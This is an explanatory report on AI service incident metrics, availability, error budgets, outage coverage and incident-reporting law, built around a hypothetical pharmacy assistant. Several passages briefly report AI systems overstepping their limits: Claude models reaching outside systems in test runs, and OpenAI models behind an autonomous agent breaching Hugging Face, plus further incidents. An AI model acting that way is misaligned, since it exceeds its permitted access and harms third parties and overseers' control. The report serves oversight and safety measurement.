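Once a company sets a target for incident times, its staff can meet it by changing the records. De Vesine and Luck, of the monitoring company Datadog, warn that mean recovery time and raw incident counts create "perverse incentives". Staff can start the clock late or declare an incident over too soon. Di Chiappari, in *Rethinking MTTR*, adds that staff can split a large incident into several smaller ones.

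GitLab, for example, aims for a mean mitigation time below 30 minutes and for containing more than 80% of severe incidents within 30 minutes. Nothing suggests that its staff manipulate these figures. The table shows how different ways of recording the pharmacy's quarter would affect such figures.

| What the pharmacy records | Incidents | Mean, minutes | Median, minutes | Contained within 30 minutes |
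|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true times | 8 | 360 | 40 | 38% |
| Every onset ten minutes late | 8 | 350 | 30 | 50% |
| The weekend incident as closed after 30 minutes, although the fault continued | 8 | 39 | 33 | 50% |
| Ten harmless five-minute alarms as extra incidents | 18 | 163 | 5 | 72% |
| The weekend incident as 100 incidents of 26 minutes each | 107 | 27 | 26 | 96% |

Customers were exposed to the same faults for the same 2,880 minutes in every row. If the weekend incident were split into 100 pieces, the pharmacy would meet both of GitLab's targets.

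This can all happen without anyone being dishonest. Software could split the weekend incident automatically if it closed an incident whenever the failure rate fell below the limit and opened a new one when the rate rose again. An engineer may believe that a fault is over when it has only paused. O'Reilly's chapter on Azure notes that teams may stop work early if nobody has agreed what counts as the end of an incident.

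GitLab also aims for its own staff or monitors, not customers, to detect more than 80% of severe incidents. This target encourages better monitoring, but it gives support teams a reason not to record complaints as incidents. The effect is worst where complaints are the main evidence of a fault, as they often are when an AI system gives wrong answers.

The pharmacy can make its detection and repair times harder to distort by having someone outside the on-call team use the logs to determine when each incident began. It can count a fault that returns within a week as the same incident and list false alarms separately. Before anyone closes an incident, the pharmacy can run its 50 fixed dosing questions, plus a few about the specific fault. On the weekend of the outdated delivery policy, a single question about delivery would have shown that the fault was still there.

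## Measuring downtime and degraded service

Detection and repair times describe how an operator handles its incidents. Customers may care more about how often they can use the service, which also depends on how many incidents there are. The usual measure is availability, and operators calculate it in two ways:

availability by time = time when customers could use the service ÷ total time

availability by requests = successful requests ÷ all requests

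A 30-day month has 720 hours, so a service that is available 99.5% of the time is down for 3.6 hours (0.005 × 720). The number of customers who notice depends on when those hours fall. The pharmacy's assistant handles 1.5 million conversations a month. If all 3.6 hours fell at night, with 20 conversations an hour, about 72 would fail, and availability measured by requests would be 99.995%. If they fell in a busy period, with 5,000 an hour, 18,000 would fail, and availability would be 98.8%.

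Counting requests usually gives a better picture of what customers experienced, but outages distort the count because one customer may send the same question ten times while another cannot load the page and sends nothing. The operator also has to define success. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes providers of hosted models that sometimes returned the standard web code for success with an error message. A monitor that reads only the code would count those failures as successes. The operator must also decide whether slow replies count as failures. They made up less than 0.3% of replies at some of these providers and almost 5% at others. At the higher rate, counting them as failures would lower 99.5% availability to about 95%.

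### Frequent short outages and rare long ones

Suppose a service fails n times over a long period, with a total uptime of U and a total downtime of D. The mean time between failures, measured from the end of one outage to the start of the next, is U ÷ n. The mean time to restore the service is D ÷ n. Dividing the top and bottom of the availability formula by n gives

availability = U ÷ (U + D) = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to restore)

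Mean repair time is a poor guide to trends, but the mean is the right average here because availability depends on total downtime.

Services with very different patterns of outages can have the same availability under this formula. Availability is 99.5% whether a service has one 3.6-hour outage a month or 216 one-minute outages. A customer with a quick question would hardly notice the short outages. But if they came at random, they would interrupt nearly half of all two-hour agent tasks, while the single long outage would interrupt less than 1%.

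*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers eight services from three providers. In the study, ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover, so neither fact alone shows which was available more of the time. Failures also followed weekly and monthly patterns. These results are dated because both companies have replaced their models since the study first appeared in January 2025.

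### Error budgets

An operator that sets a target of 99.5% has accepted that 0.5% of requests may fail. Engineers call this allowance the error budget:

error budget = (1 − target) × all requests

For the pharmacy, that is 7,500 failed conversations a month. If 5% of conversations fail, the budget lasts three days. A team can release changes quickly while it has plenty of budget left, but postpones risky releases and works on reliability when the budget is almost used up. Engineers and managers can agree on this rule before an incident, when nobody is under pressure.

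However, a simple budget treats all failures alike. Even if the pharmacy counted wrong answers as failures, the 400 wrong answers on the morning of the swapped doses would use only 5% of its budget. Bajaj proposes weighting failures by severity, so that a critical failure counts three times and a high-severity one twice. In Bajaj's example, a financial firm's credit assistant has one failure of each kind in a month and enters a warning state. The firm's chatbot has two high-severity failures but still counts as healthy, partly because it carries less risk and handles five times as many requests.

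Weighting is an improvement, but these weights are far too mild for medicine. Counting each wrong dose three times would still use only 16% of the pharmacy's error budget. A separate budget for wrong doses, set close to zero, would work better.

### How dependencies combine

A pharmacy's AI assistant needs its search tool, model and filter to work at the same time. If each is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, the operator multiplies the three figures to get the assistant's availability, about 98.5%. If the pharmacy has two models that fail independently and needs only one of them, the operator multiplies the shares of time when each is down to get the share of time when neither is available.

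| Arrangement | Calculation | Availability | Downtime in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.995 | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| Three necessary components | 0.995³ | 98.5% | 10.7 hours |
| Two independent alternatives | 1 − 0.005² | 99.9975% | 65 seconds |
| Two alternatives, plus a shared cause that disables both 0.1% of the time | 0.999 × 0.999975 | 99.9% | 44 minutes |

When a service needs all of its components, its availability depends little on whether they fail independently. It would be 98.5% if their outages never overlapped and 99.5% if they always did. Independence matters far more when any one component is enough, because the shared cause accounts for about 98% of the 44 minutes of downtime.

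Shared causes of failure are also easy to overlook. Two models from different vendors may run in the same data centre, and the software that switches between them can fail. At the pharmacy, a second model would have quoted the same swapped doses because it would have read the same leaflet database.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok had overlapping outages. The table gives the times in UTC from the providers' status pages, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

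| Service | Start | End | What it affected | Provider's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | Website, API (the interface for other companies' software), Claude Code and Cowork | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | Web, mobile apps, US APIs and Grok on X | An outage at the Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:58 | 16:55 | 15 parts of ChatGPT and four of the coding tool Codex | A routing error for the first part, none for the rest |

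Even these times are uncertain. According to Xinhua, OpenAI said the routing error lasted from about 14:43 to 15:17 and later recorded another period of errors. Claude's Sonnet 5 model had a separate incident from 12:37 to 12:56.

The providers' severity ratings are hard to compare. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's timeline, lists the incident as minor, while Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists Anthropic's as major. Yet Notebookcheck reports that US complaints on the website Downdetector peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude. ChatGPT has many more users, so the complaint counts do not show which outage was worse.

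All three providers had open incidents at the same time for 78 minutes, from 14:58 to 16:16. How surprising that is depends on how one counts downtime. The day after the outages, OpenAI reported 90-day availability of 99.64% for ChatGPT, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for its chatbot. If we assume 99.5% for Grok and that the three fail independently, they would all be down together for less than one second in 90 days.

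Counting disruptions gives a very different answer. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, lists 838 hours of disruption relevant to developers at Anthropic (5.2% of the time) and 887 at OpenAI (5.5%) between January 2025 and October 2026. By chance alone, the two companies' disruptions would overlap for about two hours a month. If Grok had problems 5% of the time, all three would overlap for about 2.3 hours over the 22 months, so a 78-minute overlap would not be remarkable. This calculation probably overstates how likely the coincidence was, since many of the disruptions were presumably milder than those of 3 September. But it also assumes that failures are equally likely at all hours. If they cluster at busy times, as the weekly pattern found by Chu and colleagues suggests, overlaps will be more common even without a shared fault.

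One dependency between two of the companies is documented. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing disclosing that Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the Colossus and Colossus II computing sites. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised on 3 September to "impacted compute partners" without naming them. The main Claude incident began within minutes of Grok's, while OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour later. A link between the Claude and Grok outages is therefore worth investigating, but neither company's public explanation establishes one.

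There is even less evidence for other suspected causes. Some coverage blamed Microsoft's Azure East US region, but Notebookcheck found no entry for it in Azure's incident history. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and that Cloudflare denied any significant disruption. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* concludes that the evidence supports overlapping outages rather than one common outage, though later post-incident reports could change this.

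Whatever the cause of the outages, a customer who used Claude as the main model and ChatGPT as the backup had a problem because both were down. Google's Gemini might have been a better backup. Its users complained too, but Google never reported an official outage (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*).

The pharmacy can check whether the two vendors fail independently by sending both a test question every minute and recording how often each fails and how often both do. If they fail together more often than the product of their separate failure rates, multiplying those rates overstates the protection from a second vendor. A few months of data would probably contain too few joint failures for a precise estimate, but even one long overlap would show that 65 seconds of joint downtime a month is too optimistic.

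### What the status pages count

The providers publish availability over a rolling 90-day window. The August figures come from Anthropic's status page (2026), and Notebookcheck collected the September figures from both companies.

| Service | 26 August 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Equivalent downtime in 90 days, September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 99.36% | 99.40% | 13.0 hours |
| Claude API | 99.46% | 99.50% | 10.8 hours |
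| Claude Code | 99.38% | 99.44% | 12.1 hours |
| Claude Cowork | 99.47% | 99.43% | 12.3 hours |
| ChatGPT | – | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | – | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| Codex | – | 100% | None |

Three of Claude's four figures rose between the two dates despite the long outage on 3 September, presumably because older downtime had dropped out of the 90-day window. Codex had 100% availability the day after OpenAI listed four of its parts as affected.

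It is unclear how either company counts partial outages. Anthropic's page distinguishes degraded performance, partial outages and major outages, but does not give the weight of each. OpenAI notes in *Elevated errors in ChatGPT conversations for Free and Go plans* that it aggregates availability across all tiers, models and error types, so an individual customer's experience may differ. A ten-hour partial outage would lower a 90-day availability figure by 0.46 percentage points if it counted in full, but by only 0.14 points if it had a weight of 30%.

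This may be one reason why *AIDA* counts Anthropic's service as disrupted about 5% of the time, roughly ten times the share of downtime on the company's own status page, although the two figures also cover different periods. Anthropic's log lists incidents on 10 of the 13 days from 12 to 24 August. On one of those days, an invalid certificate prevented some users from reaching the status page. On another, the company first posted about a six-minute login fault more than an hour after it had ended.

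Complaints are an independent source, but they have their own bias. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis of Downdetector data by the internet-testing company Ookla, which counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of complaints. Across four AI apps, the number of such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Because Ookla compared each service with its own median, a service whose user base grew quickly could pass the threshold more easily late in the period. The rise is too large to dismiss, but it does not show that downtime grew more than eightfold.

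### Available but wrong

None of these figures is a good measure of answer quality. A wrong answer that arrives on time normally counts as a success, so the pharmacy's assistant was 100% available on the morning of the swapped doses.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) proposes a way for British financial services to account for AI systems that get worse while remaining available. UK regulators already require financial firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption they can accept. Shelby argues that a limit on hours of unavailability is not enough for a service that relies on AI. For example, a model that scores loan applications may become less accurate when the firm starts lending to a new group of customers. Because the model still scores every application on time, the firm never breaches its time limit, even though its decisions get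 worse.

Under the July 2026 proposal, a firm would also decide in advance how incorrect a model's outputs can get before the service counts as failed. It would monitor changes in the inputs, test the outputs against known cases, and switch to a fallback when errors exceed the limit.

This sensibly extends a rule that firms already follow, but Shelby offers no numerical limits and has not tested the framework in a real firm. Shelby also acknowledges that monitoring is much harder when a vendor runs the model and may change it without notice. And a firm can easily set a limit it cannot measure. Suppose the pharmacy let its error rate on dosing answers exceed 2% for at most ten minutes. With five dosing questions a minute, it would have only 50 answers to judge by, and a single wrong answer would put the error rate at 2%. It would need to measure over a longer period or check every dose against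 its confirmed list.

To measure such degradation, an operator can multiply the length of each degraded period (d) by the share of requests it affected (s):

weighted degraded time = d₁ × s₁ + d₂ × s₂ + … + dₙ × sₙ

If traffic is steady, dividing the result by the total time gives the share of all requests that the faults affected. Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 misdirected about 0.8% of one model's requests for its first 24 days. If every misdirected request were degraded, that period would count as 4.6 hours of downtime, which is more than a 99.5% target allows in a month.

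On the morning of the swapped doses, the incident affected about five of the pharmacy's 35 conversations a minute, or one in seven. The 300 minutes therefore count as 43, which lowers the month's figure from 100% to 99.9%. Of those 43 minutes, 11 come from the 80 minutes of wrong doses and 31 from the 220 minutes when the assistant safely sent people to a pharmacist, so the fallback counts as almost three times as bad as the fault.

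The operator can correct this by multiplying each period by a further weight for harm. If a wrong dose counts ten times as much as a missing one, the wrong doses contribute 114 minutes and the fallback still contributes 31. The factor of ten is a judgment, so the operator should choose it before an incident and publish the unweighted times alongside the weighted ones.

### When deliberate downtime is safer

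The same comparison can help an operator decide whether to stop a service on purpose. Let q be the share of answers that are wrong, W the average harm from a wrong answer, and N the average harm from getting no answer. If correct answers do no harm, stopping is better when

q × W > N

If a wrong dose is 50 times as harmful as no dose, the pharmacy should stop giving doses once more than 2% are wrong. A film recommender should almost always stay on, because a bad suggestion is hardly worse than none. The operator rarely knows what share of outputs are wrong at the start of an incident, but when the harm from a wrong output is large and irreversible, a rough estimate is enough to justify stopping.

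A good fallback makes stopping safer because it lowers N. But Shelby warns that a fallback is not usable in practice if nobody has staffed or practised it. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm has replaced its rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and then retired the rules. If the model deteriorates, stopping it could block legitimate payments or let suspicious ones through, and either may be worse than keeping a somewhat inaccurate model. Where possible, the operator should stop only the affected function, as the pharmacy did with dosing advice.

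Availability targets can discourage operators from shutting down an unsafe system. If the pharmacy had shut down the whole assistant from 10:20 to 14:00, those 220 minutes would have exceeded the 216 that a 99.5% target allows in a month. Leaving it on while it gave wrong doses would have kept availability at 100%. The pharmacy could remove this incentive by reporting deliberate downtime separately, but engineers might then relabel ordinary outages as precautions, so someone outside the on-call team should check the logs to confirm that the answers were unsafe.

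## Which safety statistics to record and report

Availability and repair times alone don't let an operator tell a regulator whether anyone was hurt, so the operator needs a few other figures too. Each should inform a decision, because people fill in forms carelessly when nobody uses the answers.

| Statistic | Denominator | Decision it informs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-range events | Requests or outputs checked | Whether to restrict use or test more widely | Checks miss some and flag ordinary cases |
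| Incidents, by severity | Conversations or releases | Whether to slow down releases | Staff choose the severity |
| Near misses | Conversations or releases | Which safeguard to strengthen | Depends on people's willingness to report |
| Injuries and other harm | Answers that someone could act on | Whether to keep offering the function | The operator may never hear of them |
| People affected | Customers in the same period | Whom to warn | Receiving a wrong answer is not the same as being hurt by it |
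| Human overrides | Outputs that a person reviewed | How much to rely on the system | A low rate may mean that reviewers have stopped reading |
| Complaints | Customers | Where to look for silent failures | Customers complain only about faults they can see |
| How each incident was found | All recorded incidents | Where to add monitors | Leaves out incidents nobody has found |
| Incident times | Incidents, including open ones | Which stage to speed up | The onset is often uncertain |
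| Downtime and degraded service | Total time or requests | Whether to pay for a backup | A wrong answer can count as normal service |

Overrides are especially easy to misread. If a pharmacist reviews 200 of the assistant's repeat orders a day and changes two, the assistant may be making few mistakes, or the pharmacist may be too tired to notice them. The pharmacy could find out which by adding a few deliberately wrong orders, which the software would cancel even if the pharmacist approved them.

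NIST suggests that operators also document the risks they will not measure, and explain why. For the pharmacy, these would include wrong doses that parents gave but never connected with the assistant. Without such a note, a reader could read a blank in the injury column as zero injuries.

### One incident record

These statistics are only as good as the individual records behind them. Here is how the pharmacy might record the morning of the swapped doses, with an invented date and other invented details:

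| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and severity | 6 October 2026, top rating |
| System version | Prompt 41, the vendor's August model, filter 12, leaflet database of 09:00 |
| What happened | The assistant swapped adult and child doses of several painkillers |
| Onset | 09:00, from the database's update log. The last correct answer was at 08:58 and the first wrong one at 09:03 |
| Detection | 09:42, by the automatic comparison with a separate copy of the leaflets |
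| First person aware | 09:44, the engineer on call |
| First containing action | 09:55, dosing questions sent to the pharmacist |
| Containment and repair | 10:20 and 14:00 |
| Detection time | 42 minutes (between 39 and 44) |
| People affected | 400 wrong answers to between 340 and 400 people, since some asked twice without logging in |
| Harm known by 20 October | Staff reached 290 people. Three had given a wrong dose, and none reported an injury |
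| Still unknown | Harm to the other 50 to 110 people |
| Who checked the times | A reviewer from outside the on-call team |

The entry for the onset includes both the time and the evidence for it, so a later reviewer can correct the time. The alarm and the moment someone first became aware of the incident have separate entries because some legal deadlines depend on when the company knew of an incident, and the company could dispute whether an unread alarm counts as knowledge.

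The record also includes no claim that nobody was hurt. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which here is 1%. At that rate, about one of the 110 people staff could not reach would have been injured. The true figure could be higher, because a parent at the hospital with a sick child is less likely to answer the phone.

### Counts without exposure

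A count of incidents means little without a measure of how much the service was used or changed. Suppose a smaller rival had three incidents in the quarter when the pharmacy had eight:

| | The pharmacy | The rival |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 8 | 3 |
| Conversations | 4.5 million | 300,000 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 1.8 | 10 |
| Releases | 40 | 15 |
| Incidents per release | 0.2 | 0.2 |

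The rival has fewer incidents in total but many more per conversation, and both services have the same number per release. If most incidents start with a change to the system, releases are the fairest denominator, because a bad release usually causes one incident whether it reaches a thousand customers or a million. Dividing incidents by conversations therefore makes large services look safer than they are. Conversations are the right denominator for wrong answers, because each conversation is another chance to give one.

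The usual measure of exposure for driverless cars is miles driven. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) warns that its crash reports are not adjusted for mileage or fleet size, so a company with ten times as many cars will normally have more reported crashes. It also warns that companies differ in how much data their cars send back. A company whose cars automatically report every bump will record crashes that another company does not learn about.

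### Why better detection can raise the count

The number of incidents an operator records is the number that occurred multiplied by the share it noticed:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected

Suppose the pharmacy had 20 incidents in one quarter and noticed 40% of them, then had 15 in the next and noticed 80%. Its recorded incidents would rise from 8 to 12, even though the service had become more reliable.

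Anthropic found its four cases of Claude models reaching outside systems only when it searched old test runs. The count jumped in the summer of 2026 because Anthropic searched then, although the incidents had happened earlier.

To separate the two effects, an operator needs a measurement that stays the same when its monitors improve. The pharmacy could have pharmacists check a random sample of conversations every quarter, using the same criteria each time. The sample has to be fairly large. If 1% of the answers in a sample of 500 were wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.3% to 2.3%. With 5,000, it would run from 0.7% to 1.3%, but at a minute per conversation the check would take about 83 hours. That seems worth the time, because every other figure in the pharmacy's records depends on somebody noticing a fault.

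### What public databases count

Public databases have the same problems, and their compilers also disagree about what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim) counts near misses. By that definition, the swapped doses were an incident even if every parent ignored the answer. They would not count under a definition that requires an attack, or under one that requires an injury.

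Many entries also begin with a news story. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* cites more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014. These records are good evidence that AI systems fail in many ways, but they don't show how often. Journalists are more likely to cover a famous company or a strange mistake, and a pharmacy that quietly phones 290 customers may never appear in a newspaper. If the number of entries doubles in a year, the cause may be more failures, more AI systems in use, or more reporters covering the subject.

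According to Rao and colleagues, one difficulty for every kind of monitoring is the lack of information sharing about incidents. Common definitions would help. The European Commission wants its reporting rules to fit with the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework. This could eventually let researchers compare official reports with press coverage.

### Legal deadlines and what starts them

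Several laws oblige companies to report the worst incidents, but each has its own threshold and its own starting point for the deadline.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
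| EU code of practice (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The underlying legal duty has applied since 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | From 1 January 2027 |
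| NHTSA's crash-reporting order, June 2025 version | The company receives notice of a crash | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for lesser ones | Companies have had to report crashes since 2021 |

The deadlines in Article 73 of the EU AI Act are outer limits. A provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. Deployers must also tell the provider about serious incidents they identify, and the European Commission's draft guidance expects them to do so within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

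The EU changed the AI Act's application dates in July 2026. The amended Article 113 keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, which covers Article 73. But under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start in December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 therefore appears to have almost no practical effect until those rules start. Systems already on the market by those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

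For general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the shorter reporting deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The start of the reporting period is hardest to delay under NHTSA's order. The period begins when a company receives notice of a crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's claim, so the company cannot postpone it by leaving its own investigation unfinished.

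Most of the faults in the pharmacy's records would never trigger any of these reporting deadlines. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that a drop in accuracy or downtime can be an "incident or malfunction" under the Commission's draft. But it is serious only if it leads to a harm on the Act's list, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious damage to property. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of these terms are vague.

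The American state laws have even higher thresholds. *SB 53* and the RAISE Act cover only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that a stolen model or a loss of control counts in New York only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

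These thresholds can exclude real breaches. On 16 July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems, and five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible (dates from Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be.

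Later cases support their concern. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (Euractiv) reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI then confirmed a third incident, involving a German wiki. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the deadlines in the EU code did not cover that kind of event. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). With a working reporting system, the Commission should already have had the count.

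### Two operators on one timeline

Even where a reporting deadline applies, it gives an operator no incentive to notice a fault quickly. Suppose two operators' systems have the same fault, which gives 100 people a day a harmful answer, and each operator must report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

| Day | Operator with daily checks | Operator without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The fault begins | The fault begins |
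| 2 | Finds and contains the fault after 200 harmful answers. The clock starts | Has given 200 harmful answers without knowing |
| 17 | Report due | Has given 1,700 |
| 90 | | A complaint reveals the fault after 9,000. The clock starts |
| 105 | | Report due |

Both operators can file on time, and a regulator that tracked only late reports would rate them equally. An operator that never discovered the fault would have nothing to report. New York's "reasonable belief" test prevents a company from ignoring facts it already has, but does not require it to collect more. That would take a separate duty to monitor, such as the one the EU AI Act imposes on providers of high-risk systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for their monitoring plans.

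Counting the deadline from the fault's onset would create a worse problem. The second operator would already be 75 days late when it learned of the fault, so it would have a strong reason to keep quiet or claim a later onset. It makes more sense to keep counting from when the operator becomes aware of the fault, and to require every report to state when the fault began, when someone noticed it, and the evidence for both. The New York report has no such requirement, according to the insurance publisher IRMI's list of its contents. It must give a date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The Commission's draft form is longer, with five sections that include data on the system (OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*).

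None of these deadlines is meant to contain a fault. Under Article 73, the authority has another seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures. The article could even slow containment if an operator read it too cautiously, because until the authorities have been informed, it forbids investigations that alter the system in ways that could obscure the cause. But it does not forbid stopping the harm, so an operator can save a copy of the faulty version, block the dangerous answers and send an incomplete report the same day.

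### Should operators publish comparable figures?

Operators could publish these statistics as well as report them to regulators. If several pharmacies published the same figures, calculated the same way, customers could compare the pharmacies, and each pharmacy could see whether its detection times were unusual. Authorities could also notice patterns across companies that no single company would see. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives this kind of early warning as a purpose of mandatory reporting.

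Privacy is the easiest objection to answer. A report of "one injury, a four-year-old in a small town" might identify the child, but the pharmacy could publish national totals and write "fewer than five" in place of small counts.

Security concerns are harder to resolve, because a detailed account of a failure can show an attacker how to cause another, and a long detection time shows how long an attack might go unnoticed. Some of this information should therefore stay within a smaller group. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement that lets companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another, though it found details of how they use the agreement unclear. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry body behind the agreement, argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response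 serve different purposes and need different mechanisms. That is right, so private sharing between companies cannot replace reports to a regulator.

Companies may also object that the denominators are commercial secrets, since the number of conversations shows how well a product is selling. They could publish rates and let an auditor check the totals. Under New York's more protective arrangement, a new oversight office will start publishing anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents in January 2028, and it must not reveal trade secrets. Readers will be able to follow the total but not compare developers.

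The most serious objection to publication is that it can worsen under-reporting. If newspapers rank companies by their number of incidents, the company that searches hardest for its own faults will look the most dangerous. Penalties alone will not solve this. The maximum penalty for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million, which is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers it covers, and a company may expect a published incident to cost it more.

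GovAI recommends making near misses reportable and trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. US aviation has long had a similar arrangement. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names from the reports, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. A safe harbor for AI companies would need limits so that negligent operators couldn't escape the consequences just by reporting an incident. It could cover only prompt and complete reports, and leave injured customers free to sue.

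Operators could also publish figures that reward looking for faults. The pharmacy might report the error rate from its random sample, the share of planted faults its monitors caught, and the share of incidents it found before any customer complained. A company that stopped looking would have fewer incidents to report but would do worse on the last two figures.

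## Using incident records to widen the safe operating range

The pharmacy's record of the swapped doses includes the times, the system version and the number of people affected, but not how one bad file could lead to 400 wrong answers. Reviewers have to find that out in the post-incident review, which is worth the effort only if the system changes afterwards.

### From the review to a change

Suppose the reviewers find that the leaflet supplier had changed the order of two columns in its file, and that the pharmacy's import program identified columns by their position. That explains the swap, but other weaknesses made the harm worse:

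| Contributing cause | Change | Test of the change |
|---|---|---|
| The import program relied on column positions | It reads column names and rejects a file with unexpected ones | Import the faulty file again |
| The new database went to every server at once | A new database first serves 10% of conversations for an hour | Release a harmless change and check who receives it |
| The filter did not check doses | The filter blocks any dose outside a confirmed list | Load the faulty database on a copy and ask about the painkillers |
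| The alarm came 42 minutes after the onset | A new monitor compares each database with the previous one before use | Change a single dose in a test file |
| The containing setting took 25 minutes to reach every server | Servers look for new safety settings every minute | Time it in a drill |

If the pharmacy repaired only the import program, it would prevent the same mistake but not a typing error by the supplier.

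The engineers kept the faulty database, so they can reproduce the incident on a copy of the assistant. They first run their test questions on the old version, which should give the wrong doses. If it doesn't, the test can't show that the repair works. They then run the same questions on the new version and add variants such as a misplaced decimal point, because a repair can work for the original bad file but fail on similar ones. They keep the test in the set they run before every release, in case somebody later removes a safeguard that looks unnecessary.

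The staged release would have limited the harm. Customers ask about the affected painkillers five times a minute, so a bad database that served 10% of conversations for an hour would produce about 30 wrong answers instead of 400. At 1%, it would produce about three, but a monitor that scored one answer in ten would probably miss them all, so the pharmacy should score every answer during this stage.

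Checking later that the changes worked is harder, because a year without a fault is weak evidence. If such faults occur once a year on average, the chance of going a year without one is 37% even if the changes did nothing, and the chance of going three years is 5%. A better check is for someone outside the team to plant the faulty file in the copy again after a few months and see whether each safeguard still responds.

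### When new releases have to stop

Engineers divide their time between repairs and new features, and each new release can introduce another fault. A team can use its error budget to decide when repairs take priority. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives rules for a fictional game service at Google. If the service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all releases, including changes to data, until the service is back within its target. The only exceptions are top-priority problems and security fixes. Thurgood's reason is that changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages.

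The policy also requires a post-incident review whenever one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget. The review must include at least one top-priority action to address the root cause. For the pharmacy, with 1.4 million conversations in four weeks and a target of 99.5%, the budget is 7,000 failures, so an incident must cause more than 1,400 to require a review. The 400 wrong doses would exceed that threshold only if the pharmacy also counted the 1,100 dosing questions that the assistant safely sent to a pharmacist. The pharmacy therefore needs a second rule that requires a review of any dangerous answer, however few customers received it.

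Thurgood's team must also work on reliability if it has misclassified errors that would otherwise have exceeded the budget. This clause matters a great deal for AI systems because monitors often count wrong answers as successes.

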